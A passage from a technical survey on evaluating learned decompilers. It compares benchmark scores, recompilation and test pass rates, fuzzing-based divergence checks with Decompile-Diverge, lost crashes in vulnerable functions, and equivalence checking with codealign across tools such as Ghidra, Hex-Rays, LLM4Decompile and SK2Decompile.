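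Scores on the same benchmark can also depend heavily on the input. Tan and colleagues measured only 4.4% for GPT-4o on unoptimised ExeBench functions, a fifth of what Armengol-Estapé and colleagues reported for the older ChatGPT. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues gave SLaDe and ChatGPT the compiler's assembly output, which developers rarely release. Tan and colleagues disassembled finished binaries instead, and with a standard build they could compile only 2,621 of the 5,000 test functions. In their example, the source function uses types such as `Ltc4151State`, which are absent from the binary. GPT-4o replaced them with integers and pointers, and the result did not compile.

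### Training on code from real projects

The ExeBench functions that come with runnable tests are simpler than ordinary code. In *Decompile-Bench*, Tan and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, and found an average of 2.1 for these functions against 3.6 for a random sample of GitHub code. They therefore built a new training set from 3,961 GitHub projects. They compiled each project at four optimisation levels, matched each binary function to its complete source function, and discarded trivial library helpers and near-duplicates. About two million of the 100 million pairs remained, with an average complexity of 4.5.

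They then trained the 1.3-billion-parameter LLM4Decompile-End further on a tenth of the new pairs and tested it on two sets of translated Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP.

| System | HumanEval: similarity (%) | HumanEval: tests passed (%) | MBPP: similarity (%) | MBPP: tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 18.5 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 16.0 |
| IDA | 21.2 | 18.2 | 23.2 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.1 | 13.4 | 39.2 | 19.9 |
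| LLM4Decompile-End, 1.3 billion | 38.3 | 16.2 | 40.4 | 20.5 |
| The same model after further training | 46.2 | 20.9 | 49.3 | 24.9 |

The new data raised both edit similarity and the share of tests passed. But IDA, the commercial tool that includes Hex-Rays, passes almost as many MBPP tests as the best model, even though its edit similarity is less than half as high. On HumanEval, GPT-4.1-mini has nearly twice Ghidra's edit similarity but passes slightly fewer tests.

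The baseline of 16.2% is surprisingly low next to the 45.4% from 2024. Model size explains part of the gap, since the 45.4% came from the 6.7-billion-parameter model and the 1.3-billion one scored 27.3%. The rest must come from the test or its set-up, because Ghidra, which involves no training, also fell from 20.1% to 13.6%. *Decompile-Bench* does not explain the drop. Ghidra lost most at optimisation level O0, where it fell from 34.8% to 13.1%, and lost nothing at O1. This may be because the new translations mix C and C++, and unoptimised C++ tends to leave even simple library operations as calls to separate functions. A decompiler that sees one function at a time would then see mostly calls. This is a guess, though, and the learned model did worse at every level, not only at O0.

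Tan and colleagues also trained the same model on 200,000 pairs from the unfiltered collection. On MBPP, its similarity rose from 40.4% to 42.1% and its pass rate fell from 20.5% to 18.2%. (On HumanEval the pass rate fell by only a third of a point, too little to mean much.) They describe this as a small gain in readability accompanied by more logical errors, where the code is plausible but incorrect.

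For a more realistic test, and to avoid exercises that models may have memorised, they collected about 60,000 functions from GitHub projects created in 2025. This set has no tests, so they could score only the text. The model trained on unfiltered data reached an edit similarity of 29.0%, and the one trained on filtered data reached 29.5%. These scores are almost the same, but on MBPP the model trained on unfiltered data passes 18.2% of the tests and the one trained on filtered data passes 24.9%.

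The paper's readability score, the Relative Readability Index, has a similar weakness because it does not depend on what the code does. It parses each output into a syntax tree, extracts a fixed list of features and combines them into a number between 0 and 1. On HumanEval, the fine-tuned models score near 0.75, IDA 0.44 and Ghidra 0.38. The score is also relative to the other systems in the comparison, so LLM4Decompile-End gets 0.74 in one of the paper's tables and 0.55 in another.

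### Compiling and passing

Recompilability is easier to measure than correctness because it requires only a compiler. How well it predicts correctness depends on the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report how strongly compiling and passing were correlated, and from this one can work out how many of the outputs that compiled were right. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that pass, $q$ the share that compile and $r$ the correlation between the two. Because an output can't pass without compiling,

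$$r^2 = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{q} = p + r^2(1-p).$$

For SLaDe on unoptimised x86 code, $r = 0.94$ and $p = 0.595$, so about 95% of the outputs that compiled also passed. For ChatGPT, $r = 0.53$ and $p = 0.222$, which gives 44%. Choosing among five candidates raises SLaDe's figure, but the gap also comes from how the two models fail. SLaDe mostly fails by passing the wrong arguments to functions defined elsewhere, which a compiler can often detect. ChatGPT more often writes a valid program that behaves differently from the original.

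The types of error also depend on the functions tested. On ExeBench, Tan and colleagues traced 50% of LLM4Decompile-End's errors to undeclared functions and 28% to misused structures. On HumanEval-Decompile, whose functions stand alone, 64% of the errors were programs that ran but gave wrong answers. These programs made up about 35% of all outputs, while 45% of outputs passed.

*Does Representation Matter?* (Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez, presented at a workshop in February 2026) reports a larger experiment on general-purpose models. The researchers chose 306 ExeBench functions, spread over cyclomatic complexities from 1 to 11, and compiled them without optimisation. They gave five commercial models each function in four forms: disassembly, and the low-, medium- and high-level intermediate languages of the decompiler Binary Ninja, which come progressively closer to C. They repeated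 every combination ten times.

Given disassembly, Claude Sonnet 4 produced code that compiled 98.5% of the time and passed all its tests 74.8% of the time. (The paper's text at one point attributes the 74.8% to GPT-4.1, but its chart shows 65.3% for that model.) GPT-4o-mini's code compiled 89.4% of the time and passed all its tests 13.7% of the time, so about three quarters of its outputs compiled but failed at least one test.

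With Binary Ninja's high-level language as input, GPT-4o-mini's code compiled 71.6% of the time, less often than with disassembly, but the share of compiled outputs that passed the tests rose from 15.3% to 45.8%. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues call this a trade-off between recompilation and correctness. The share of all outputs that were correct rose from 13.7% to about 33%, so the high-level language was the better input for producing working code, even though choosing by recompilability would have favored disassembly. The larger models gained little from the high-level language and sometimes did better with disassembly.

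Only 3.3% to 8.8% of outputs passed some of their tests and failed others. Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues take this as a sign that a model either recovers a function's meaning or misses it entirely. But the share would also be low if the tests rarely included the inputs on which a nearly correct function fails. Fuzzing the functions that pass every test is a way to tell the two explanations apart.

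The number of paths through a function was a weak predictor of failure. Halstead effort, an estimate calculated from a function's operators and operands of how hard its code is to understand, was a much better one. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 86% of functions in the lowest band of effort and on 11% in the highest, so a benchmark's average score depends greatly on which functions it includes.

The study used only unoptimised code. Its prompt fixed the function's name as `func0` and its parameters as `var1`, `var2` and so on, so the results are little help in judging readability. The commercial models' training data may also have included the ExeBench functions. The researchers ran the experiment in June 2025, and stronger models have since appeared, so later equivalence checks of GPT-5.5 are a better guide to the current state of the art.

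### Putting the decompiled function back into the program

A benchmark built around isolated functions and their return values misses much of what real code does, such as changing global variables or writing to memory that other functions read. *DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to *Decompile-Bench*, tested decompiled functions inside the programs they came from. It used 23,400 functions from 130 open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continually runs such projects on generated inputs to find bugs.

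For each function, Gao and colleagues compiled the source into a small library, decompiled the library and tried to recompile the result. If this worked, they loaded the recompiled function alongside the original program and overwrote the first instructions of the original function with a jump to the new one. They then ran the whole program on a fixed set of inputs and recorded how many times each conditional statement came out true and how many times false. They treated a function as correct if these counts matched those from a run with the original source, and they call the share of correct functions the coverage equivalence rate.

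This test is stricter than checking a return value, because an error in one function can change a branch elsewhere in the program. But it misses wrong values that never affect a branch, and it covers only the collected inputs, because the researchers did not let the fuzzer generate new ones.

The study compared six traditional decompilers (Hex-Rays, Ghidra, RetDec, Binary Ninja, angr and Dewolf) with language models. The abstract counts six language models, but the results list seven. LLM4Decompile and a commercial service called MLM specialise in decompilation. The other five are general-purpose models, which were given Hex-Rays output and three worked examples and asked to improve the output. The table shows some of the averages over five optimisation settings, and its last column is the third column divided by the second.

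| System | Compiled (%) | Same branch record (%) | Same record, among those that compiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 58.3 | 41.8 | 72 |
| Ghidra | 41.3 | 27.8 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 34.6 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.3 | 32.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.2 | 25.4 | 44 |
| MLM | 31.9 | 20.0 | 63 |
| LLM4Decompile | 26.4 | 16.4 | 62 |

The abstract says that methods based on language models surpass commercial tools in understandability "despite 52.2% lower functionality correctness". This figure matches the relative gap between MLM (20.0%) and Hex-Rays (41.8%), a difference of about 22 percentage points. It is not an average over the language models, since GPT-4o was 17.2% below Hex-Rays and LLM4Decompile about 61% below.

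GPT-4o-mini's outputs compiled as often as those of Hex-Rays, but far fewer of them behaved like the original program. Gao and colleagues found that this was partly because the model mishandled calls to functions it did not know. In one case it renamed `xmlSAX2ErrMemory()` to `handle_xml_memory_error()`, which does not exist. A compiler building a library only warns about an unknown function, so the code counts as compiled but fails when it runs.

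The specialised models' code compiled only about half as often as GPT-4o's, but when it compiled, it was about as likely to be correct. The failures seem to come from types that the models used without a valid definition. LLM4Decompile's output caused 10,066 errors of this kind and MLM's 7,705, compared with 488 for GPT-4o and 16 for Hex-Rays. Some of the functions that failed to compile might have been correct with the definitions in place, so the models' low scores are partly due to missing definitions rather than misread logic.

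All five general-purpose models started from Hex-Rays output and ended with fewer correct functions than Hex-Rays alone. This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o raised Ghidra's pass rate from 20% to 35%. The likely explanation is that Ghidra's output in that experiment often failed because of simple problems such as undefined types. Gao and colleagues added the project's declarations and automatically corrected each decompiler's common errors before compiling, so a language model had less to repair but could still break working code. In their examples, GPT-4o dropped an argument that looked unused, which breaks calls to the function, and invented a type called `archive_t`. It also replaced Hex-Rays' awkward but correct access to a structure with `ses.socket1`, a field the structure doesn't have.

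Gao and colleagues measured understandability by having another language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, compare outputs in pairs with the original source as a reference. It chose a winner on each of twelve criteria, such as clear control flow, meaningful names and readable memory accesses. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, as used in chess. MLM scored 1581 and Hex-Rays 1162, so on the usual scale MLM would win about nine comparisons in ten. In one function, Hex-Rays wrote `*((_DWORD *)ptr + 2) = a1` and MLM wrote `leak->type = type`.

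Two people judged 30 samples to check the choices of the model used as judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Overall agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest on names, at 0.53 for whether they were meaningful and 0.66 for whether they were accurate, so the judge was least reliable on the part of the code that learned decompilers guess most. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was also one of the systems tested, and a model may rate output that resembles its own more highly.

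The twelve criteria include whether the function's core behaviour is correct. Gao and colleagues report that the rankings on individual criteria closely matched the overall ranking, with the language models ahead. If that holds for correctness too, the judge, which had the original source, rated the language models above Hex-Rays on correctness, while Hex-Rays did better when the programs were run. The two tests measure slightly different things, because the judge could credit a function whose only fault was a missing definition. Even so, the ranking is a reason to doubt that a language model's reading of decompiled code can substitute for running it.

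The language models were handicapped because they did not receive the project's type definitions, which the recompilation step used, and could not use compiler errors to revise their output. But the projects are popular and public, so general-purpose models may have had the advantage of training on their source code. For example, GPT-4o added the line `#include "sudo_debug.h"` to a function from `sudo`, though its input contained no such header. It could have inferred the name from other names in the function or memorized it from the real code. The test covers only x86-64 code, and the models date from 2024.

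### Repairing output until it compiles

In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (May 2026) studied the gap between compiling and behaving correctly. They ran five decompilers on their benchmark and had language models repair the output over as many as 50 rounds of compiler errors. The decompilers included IDA, Ghidra, RetDec and angr, so the main results concern rule-based output repaired by language models and are only weak evidence about learned decompilers.

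The researchers wrote 240 small test functions, grouped them into eight source files and compiled these with different compilers, optimisation settings and processor types, producing 640 binaries. After a model repaired the decompiled code, they ran each program alongside the original and compared the two programs' library calls, output and other behaviour. With the best combination of decompiler and repair model, 22.3% of programs at least partly matched the original, about 50 percentage points below the share that recompiled. Only 1.2% printed exactly the same output.

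The 1.2% could reflect much higher accuracy per function. A file holds 30 functions on average, so if one wrong function is enough to make the printed output wrong and errors are independent, 86% accuracy per function would give correct output for about 1% of programs. The choice of decompiler changed function-level results by a factor of 20, and the choice of repair model by a factor of 1.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that engineering effort should go into decompilers rather than larger repair models.

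Among the compiler settings, code compiled at O3 had the lowest readability scores after decompilation but the highest functional scores. Gao and colleagues and the LLM4Decompile team found the reverse for correctness, so the effect of optimisation may depend on the test programs and on how much repair the researchers allow.

One of the benchmark's functions takes five signed integers and returns the index of the first that is zero or negative. Angr produced a tidy chain of `if` and `else if` statements but declared the arguments as `unsigned int`, so the recompiled function gives wrong answers for negative numbers. Ghidra's version is correct but awkward to read, with an assignment in the middle of a condition and a branch that returns `(0 < e) + 4`. Angr is a rule-based tool, so language models are not the only decompilers that produce clean code with the wrong behaviour.

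## Fuzzing against the original: code that passes its tests and still behaves differently

To find out whether decompiled functions that pass their tests are correct, researchers have to run them on many more inputs. Liu and colleagues do this with a tool called Decompile-Diverge in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*.

Decompile-Diverge relies on fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer randomly changes the inputs it already has and keeps those that reach code no earlier input reached. In *BIN2WRONG*, Yang and Nagy found 48 new bugs in traditional decompilers by generating new programs to decompile. Decompile-Diverge instead generates new inputs for an existing function.

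### How the comparison works

Decompile-Diverge uses the original function's source code to write a driver, a small program that reads raw bytes from a file, turns them into arguments of the right types and calls the function. For the array-sum function used earlier, a driver would build a list of integers from the bytes and set `n` to its length. The tool can write drivers for functions that take ordinary numbers, strings, arrays that come with a length, and numeric buffers of limited size. Functions with more complicated arguments, such as pointers to pointers, need hand-written drivers, and Liu and colleagues wrote seven.

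The fuzzer AFL++ then runs the original function through the driver to collect inputs, for up to five minutes if the function comes from a benchmark and ten if it comes from a real project. This finishes before any decompiled code runs, so the inputs don't depend on the decompiler under test. Next, the decompiled function replaces the original in the test program, and both versions run on every input.

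The tool builds each decompiled function twice, once with AddressSanitizer and once as an ordinary unoptimised build. AddressSanitizer stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't, and the tool uses that build to detect crashes and hangs. After each call, the tool records the return value, the bytes the function wrote and the program's global variables, and compares them with those from the original. It ignores the stack, the heap and the registers, because recompiling can rearrange these without changing what the function does. It also masks stored memory addresses, which can differ between runs. For functions from real projects, a difference counts only if it recurs in four further runs.

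A decompiled function is "matched" if it agrees with the original on every input the fuzzer tried. It may still differ on other inputs, so the matched rates are upper bounds on how often the code is right, and the divergence rates are lower bounds on how often it is wrong.

How tight these bounds are depends on the inputs. On average, they reach 98% of each function's lines and 96% of its branches on HumanEval, 90% and 82% on GitHub functions, and 84% and 74% on functions with known vulnerabilities. Extending the fuzzing from one minute to five reached new code in only 22 of the roughly 2,500 benchmark functions. But coverage only records which lines ran, not the values they ran on, so fuzzing can run a line on many small inputs and still miss an error that appears only for very large numbers.

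Because Decompile-Diverge compares values, it can also catch wrong numbers that the branch counts of Gao and colleagues would miss.

### A function that passes ten tests out of ten

ExeBench contains a function called `decode6`, which converts a running number `v` into a column `x` and a row `y` of a grid. It fills the grid in vertical bands six columns wide, and the last band takes whatever columns remain. Here is the original, with comments added:

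```c
void decode6(long v, long width, long height, long *x, long *y) {
    long w, D = 6;                 // D is the width of the current band
    long col = v / (height*6);     // number of the band that holds v
    long maxcol = (width-4) / 6;   // number of the last band
    if (col >= maxcol) {
        col = maxcol;
        D = width - maxcol*6;      // columns left for the last band
    }
    w = v - col*height*6;          // position within the band
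    *x = col*6 + w%D;
    *y = height-1 - w/D;
}
```

For `v` = 100 in a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, integer division of `v` by the 48 cells in a full band gives 2. `maxcol` is 12 / 6, also 2, so this is the last band, and `D` becomes 16 − 12 = 4. The two earlier bands hold 96 cells, which leaves `w` = 4. The column is 12 + (4 mod 4) = 12 and the row is 7 − 4/4 = 6, so the answer is (12, 6).

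SK2Decompile's version is shorter and looks equally reasonable:

```c
void decode6(long i, long n, long m, long *x, long *y) {
    long k, l, r = 6;              // r does the work of both 6 and D
    k = i / (m*r);
    l = (n-4) / r;
    if (k >= l) {
        k = l;
        r = n - l*r;
    }
    *x = (i - k*m*r) % r + k*r;
    *y = m-1 - (i - k*m*r) / r;
}
```

The original uses the constant 6 for the width of the earlier bands and the variable `D` for the width of the current one. SK2Decompile merged the two into `r`. On the same input, `r` becomes 4, so the code treats the earlier bands as four columns wide too. It computes 100 − 2 × 8 × 4 = 36, which gives column (36 mod 4) + 8 = 8 and row 7 − 36/4 = −2. The result, (8, −2), is outside the grid. The code gets every cell of the last band wrong, which is a quarter of this grid.

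SK2Decompile's version passes all ten shipped tests. The tests' arguments all lie between 0 and 124, and none falls in the last band. Outside that band, `r` stays at 6 and merging the variables does no harm. The fuzzer found inputs that reach the last band, and the version agreed with the original on only 70 of 100 inputs.

LLM4Decompile also passed all ten tests and matched the original on 66 of the 100 inputs, but its mistake is different. It replaced the test `col >= maxcol` with a comparison between the running number and `maxcol*height*6`. The two tests give the same result for positive numbers of ordinary size. But for a grid 10,000,000,000 columns wide and 1,000,000,000 rows high, the product is about 10¹⁹, which is too large for a 64-bit integer and wraps around to a negative number. The code then puts cell 0 in the last band and returns a row of about −2 × 10¹⁸.

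Nobody is likely to use a grid that large. The two conditions also disagree when the height is negative, which a fuzzer will try too. Liu and colleagues describe the inputs that shipped tests miss as legitimate. That description fits SK2Decompile's error, which occurs on an ordinary 16-by-8 grid, but LLM4Decompile's error might never matter in the program that `decode6` came from. Decompile-Diverge counts both errors as divergences, so its rates include some differences that no real caller would notice.

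Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched the original on all 100 inputs. Their output for this function keeps the original's arithmetic.

### How often passing code diverges

Liu and colleagues tested eight systems in nine configurations, along with Ghidra and Hex-Rays. The systems not yet discussed are AutoDecompiler, which reads assembly; DeGPT, which edits Ghidra's output; and GLM-5.2, a general-purpose language model not trained specially for decompilation. The researchers used GLM-5.2 both to refine Hex-Rays output and to decompile end to end. They also replaced the old OpenAI model that DeGPT originally called with a newer Qwen model, and label the result DeGPT-Qwen.

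The table gives the share of functions that compiled and passed every shipped test, and the share of those that diverged anyway.

| System | HumanEval: passed (%) | Of these, diverged (%) | ExeBench: passed (%) | Of these, diverged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 81 | 2 | 58 | 1 |
| Hex-Rays | 86 | 1 | 75 | 5 |
| DeGPT-Qwen | 81 | 1 | 59 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 61 | 1 | 67 | 6 |
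| SK2Decompile | 50 | 4 | 69 | 6 |
| LLM4Decompile | 85 | 7 | 61 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 72 | 5 | 64 | 5 |
| SLaDe | 51 | 4 | 42 | 3 |
| Nova | 34 | 13 | 31 | 10 |

Across the three benchmarks with tests, 12,133 decompiler outputs passed, but 4.9% of them diverged from the original under fuzzing. In 77% of these cases, the code produced different output without crashing. The total seems to include Ghidra and Hex-Rays, because the learned systems' pass rates account for fewer than 10,000 passing outputs. Excluding these two traditional tools would raise the divergence rate to about 5.5%. The highest reliable rate, Nova's 13% on HumanEval, comes from only about seven functions.

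Roughly 95% of the code that passed its shipped tests also passed fuzzing. This supports Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues' view that a model usually either recovers a function or misses it, and it makes shipped tests a reasonable, if generous, measure of correctness on these benchmarks. By the published totals, the shipped tests caught about five in six of the divergences that the fuzzer's inputs revealed.

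Liu and colleagues report that the shipped tests miss between 3% and 45% of divergences, depending on the case. On HumanEval, 15% of LLM4Decompile's functions diverged, and about 40% of those had passed every shipped test. Fuzzing also misses some divergences. Of all the outputs scored both ways, 1.2% failed a shipped test but matched on every generated input.

Subtracting the functions that pass their tests but diverge from the original under fuzzing lowers the scores only slightly, but it can change a ranking. LLM4Decompile passes more of the shipped tests than Ghidra, 85% to 81% on HumanEval and 61% to 58% on ExeBench. After the subtraction, both score about 79% on HumanEval, and Ghidra leads by about a point on ExeBench. LLM4Decompile keeps its lead on the third benchmark, MBPP, at about 77% to 72%.

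On HumanEval, 1% of Ghidra's functions behave differently from the original, and nearly all its other failures are functions that don't compile. A user will therefore notice most of Ghidra's failures without running the code. Almost all of LLM4Decompile's functions compile, but 15% behave differently from the original.

### Why Ghidra scores 81% here and 20% elsewhere

Ghidra's 81% is hard to reconcile with the 20.1% that Tan and colleagues reported for it on essentially the same exercises in the LLM4Decompile paper. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

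Optimisation explains at most a small part of the gap. Even if Liu and colleagues used only unoptimised code, on which Ghidra scored 34.8% in the LLM4Decompile paper, a gap of 46 points would remain.

The rest probably comes from what Ghidra's output is compiled with. Tan and colleagues compiled the decompiled code together with the C tests. In Ghidra's version of `func0`, the undefined return type would stop compilation, and GPT-4o fixed this by adding one line, `typedef unsigned int undefined4;`. Ghidra also reordered the arguments, so a test that passes the list first won't compile against its version. If the test and the function are in separately compiled files, the swapped order does no harm, because the threshold is passed in the same register either way. Neither problem depends on whether Ghidra recovered the function's logic correctly. Its version also refers to a constant by its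 address, which a typedef cannot fix, so `func0` itself might fail in either set-up.

LLM4Decompile's best model passed 80.5% of the unoptimised functions in the original paper, and Liu and colleagues measured 85%. Ghidra's score rose much more, from 35% to 81%. A learned decompiler writes ordinary C with ordinary types, so its score depends much less on the definitions that a test harness provides.

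The same gap exists for Hex-Rays, which passed 86% here but, as part of IDA, only 18.2% in the *Decompile-Bench* tests (Tan and colleagues). Yet *SK²Decompile* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that Ghidra and IDA excel at functional correctness. The two papers share some authors, and the statement makes sense only if most of the *Decompile-Bench* failures were failures to compile. LLM4Decompile mentions an earlier system, DecGPT, that raised the re-executability of IDA's output to over 75% by giving a language model the error messages.

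Decompile-Diverge probably supplies many of the missing definitions, because the decompiled function goes into a test program built around the original source. It doesn't supply all of them, since the error messages for many of Ghidra's remaining compilation failures contain one of its placeholders. Getting Ghidra's code to compile is fiddly even with a header file exported by Ghidra. In a blog post, the security researcher Edward Schwartz shows a long list of compiler errors from one such file, including one that arises because the file declares `sigaction` as both a type and a function.

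The 20% score is a fair estimate of how often Ghidra's output compiles unmodified, while the 81% score is a better guide to how often Ghidra recovers what the function does. Much of the lead that learned decompilers had over Ghidra in the 2024 benchmark therefore came from writing code that compiles without help.

The harness can also lower a learned system's score. SK2Decompile scores about 70% on HumanEval in its own paper but 50% here. This may be partly because the compile check used in its training includes the correct header file, which an ordinary test harness doesn't have.

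### Functions from real projects

To build a harder test than the standard benchmarks, Liu and colleagues chose 300 functions from 132 GitHub libraries that had no released tests for individual functions. They considered only functions that the tool could run and did not select them based on any model's performance. The median function was 23 lines long. Nine of the originals failed to build in the test harness, leaving 291.

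| System | Compiled (%) | Matched (%) | Diverged, among those that compiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | under 2 |
| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | about 4 |
| DeGPT-Qwen | 74 | 69 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80 | 71 | 10 |
| SK2Decompile | 41 | 32 | 20 |
| LLM4Decompile | 90 | 62 | 31 |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41 | 28 | about 32 |

Rewriting Ghidra's output with LLM4Decompile raised the share of functions that compile from 75% to 90% but lowered the share that behave like the original from 74% to 62%. Both versions matched the original on 137 functions, only Ghidra's on 77, only LLM4Decompile's on 42, and neither on 35. The difference between 77 and 42 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). Most of LLM4Decompile's divergences were wrong values, and about a sixth were new crashes.

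If Ghidra's version of a function compiles, it is almost certainly right, at least as far as this test can detect. LLM4Decompile's version has nearly a one-in-three chance of being wrong even when it compiles, and the compiler gives no warning.

A user could combine the two by keeping Ghidra's version wherever it compiles and using LLM4Decompile's elsewhere. At most four of Ghidra's functions compiled but behaved differently from the original, so Ghidra's version must have failed to compile for nearly all of the 42 functions that only LLM4Decompile got right. The combination would match the original on about 87% of the functions, more than either system alone. This assumes, optimistically, that Ghidra's code would compile as often for the user as it did in the harness.

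GLM-5.2 was a more careful refiner, but it also made the code worse on average. Hex-Rays' output matched the original on 78% of functions before GLM-5.2 rewrote it and on 71% afterward. This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for general-purpose models.

Few functions from the four systems missing from the table compiled, with 11% for Nova, 7% for AutoDecompiler, 2% for Idioms and none for SLaDe. Their results are a poor measure of how well they recover a function's logic. SLaDe requires each function to compile by itself, which library functions that depend on a project's headers can't do. Idioms gives helper functions its own names, such as `hash_get`, so its code calls functions that don't exist in the test program and the build fails, though a person reading the code would lose very little.

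Nova and AutoDecompiler did better on the standard benchmarks, where 58% to 86% of Nova's functions compiled and 8% to 25% of AutoDecompiler's. GLM-5.2, given only assembly, produced code that compiled for 41% of the GitHub functions and matched the original on 28%, well ahead of both. Training specifically for decompilation may not carry over to unfamiliar code, but GLM-5.2 also differs from the specialised models in size and in the rest of its training, and Liu and colleagues call the result only an observation.

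### Crashes that disappear

Security analysts often decompile programs to look for vulnerabilities, so it matters whether a vulnerability survives decompilation. Liu and colleagues collected 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 94 open-source projects. These functions were longer, with a median of 47 lines. Each came with its original type definitions, helper functions, and inputs that make the original crash. When the fuzzer found no such input, the researchers built one by hand.

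A further label for this set, crash absence, covers cases where the original crashes on the known input and the decompiled version does not. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of the 287 functions, and the crash was absent in 25 of them. That is 8.7% of all the functions (95% confidence interval 6.0% to 12.5%), or about one in seven of those that compiled. GLM-5.2, working from assembly, produced code that compiled for 66 functions, and the crash was absent in 11 of them. Ghidra's output compiled for only 85 functions, but the crash was present in all of them. With Hex-Rays, the crash was absent in three functions.

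A small change in the decompiled code can remove a crash. Suppose a function copies its input into a 16-byte buffer without checking the length. If the decompiled code declares a 64-byte buffer, a 40-byte input no longer overflows it. An added length check would have the same effect. An analyst reading the code would see no bug, and fuzzing the recompiled version with that input wouldn't reveal one either. Liu and colleagues trace the missing crashes to type widths, constants and checks that the decompiler introduced. Since the vulnerabilities and their fixes are public, a model might also have seen the repaired function in training, but the results don't show whether this happened.

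LLM4Decompile compiled more than twice as many of these functions as Ghidra, so it had many more chances to lose a crash. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues added the missing definitions to Ghidra's and Hex-Rays's output without changing the functions, and scored it again. The refinement systems had produced 114 versions that either diverged or lost the crash. In 71 of these cases, the traditional decompiler's version of the same function matched the original. In 27 it was also wrong, and in 16 it still didn't compile. So at least 62% of the errors were introduced during refinement.

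The absence of a crash on one input does not prove that the vulnerability is gone, because another input might still trigger it. Conversely, 10 of LLM4Decompile's functions still crashed but returned a different value or changed a global variable, and a test that looked only for crashes would have passed them.

### Introduced symbols and wrong behaviour

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the divergence to introduced symbols. On the GitHub set, 53% of the compiled functions with an introduced symbol diverged, compared with 20% of those without one. On the vulnerable functions, counting missing crashes as divergences, the figures were 59% and 31%.

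The systems that rewrite the most also tend to diverge the most. DeGPT-Qwen edits Ghidra's output in place and removes about 16% of its placeholders, synthetic names and raw offsets. GLM-5.2, as a refiner, removes 40%, and LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile remove about 98%. Among functions that compiled, DeGPT-Qwen diverged on 7%, GLM-5.2 on 10%, LLM4Decompile on 31% and SK2Decompile on 20%. But DeGPT-Qwen leaves most of what makes Ghidra's code hard to read, and on the GitHub functions it still matched the original less often than Ghidra alone.

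LLM4Decompile and SK2Decompile remove the same share, but their errors appear at different stages. LLM4Decompile keeps most fields and function calls and makes small changes, such as a different type name or an altered constant, that still compile but later cause wrong behaviour. SK2Decompile renames much more, including the function it is decompiling, and changes how variables are stored. Many of its errors stop the code from compiling, so they aren't counted in the divergence figures. A low divergence rate can therefore come from careful rewriting or from code that mostly fails to compile.

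None of this proves that introduced symbols cause the errors. Functions that use many complicated types are harder to decompile and give a model more names to make up, so those types could lead to both the introduced symbols and the wrong behaviour. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues compared only functions of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain it, but they say that difficulty and the number of types may still play a part.

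The manual check described earlier showed that most of these symbols rename or replace something real, so it would also be misleading to call them all inventions. A new name is harmless by itself, but a substitute may change what the code does. For example, a project's own memory-allocation wrapper might fill the new memory with zeros, which the standard `malloc` does not do. To separate the effect of the symbols from that of difficult functions, researchers could put the original symbols back into the functions that diverged, change nothing else, and run the same inputs again.

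## Equivalence proofs: checking learned decompilers without running the code

Fuzzing a decompiled function requires compiling and running it, which is often impossible. A function from an unknown binary may call functions that nobody has decompiled, read global variables with no declaration, and use structures that the decompiler never defined. Decompile-Diverge fills these gaps with the original source code, which an analyst doesn't have. If the binary is malware, running parts of it is also dangerous.

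Tests are hard to produce even with the source code. A function that searches a binary tree needs a correctly ordered tree as input, and one that writes to a network socket needs an open connection. Idioms (Dramko et al.) reports that tests could be generated for only 15.4% of the functions in ExeBench. Only 1.9% of the functions in ExeBench's test split use a structure or another type that the programmer defined, compared with 53.4% in RealType, a dataset of GitHub functions built for Idioms.

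Two functions $f$ and $g$ are equivalent if $f(x) = g(x)$ for every input $x$. A static check tries to prove this without running the code. No general procedure can always decide whether two functions are equivalent, so any checker must sometimes be wrong or give up. A checker is sound if it never accepts two functions that differ, and complete if it never rejects two that agree. Unit tests are complete but unsound, because they try only some inputs. Static checkers for decompilers aim to be sound, so they reject some correct code.

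### Matching operations with codealign

A decompiled function and its original should implement the same algorithm, because one came from the other. Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2025), in *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers*, use this fact in a tool called codealign. It breaks both functions into single operations and pairs those that must produce the same value. Parameters match by position, and constants match if they are identical. Two operations match if they apply the same operator to matching operands under matching conditions. If every operation is paired, the functions are "perfectly aligned".

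One of their examples walks through a list and returns the highest status it finds. The original source contains these lines:

```c
if (this_status > best_status)
    best_status = this_status;
```

A trained model used one variable for both values:

```c
if (match > match)
    match = match;
```

The condition is never true, so the function returns the status of the last item in the list. SK2Decompile made the same kind of mistake when it merged two variables in `decode6`. Codealign matches the operations that walk through the list, but finds no match for the comparison. CodeBERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two pieces of code are, gives this wrong version 0.905. It gives only 0.848 to two equivalent versions of a short `main` function, one of which declares unused arguments.

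In another example, the original code calls `write` repeatedly until it has sent the whole message. A fine-tuned model's version calls `write` once and reports success even if it sent only part of the message. A test would probably miss this, because the two versions behave identically whenever the first call sends everything.

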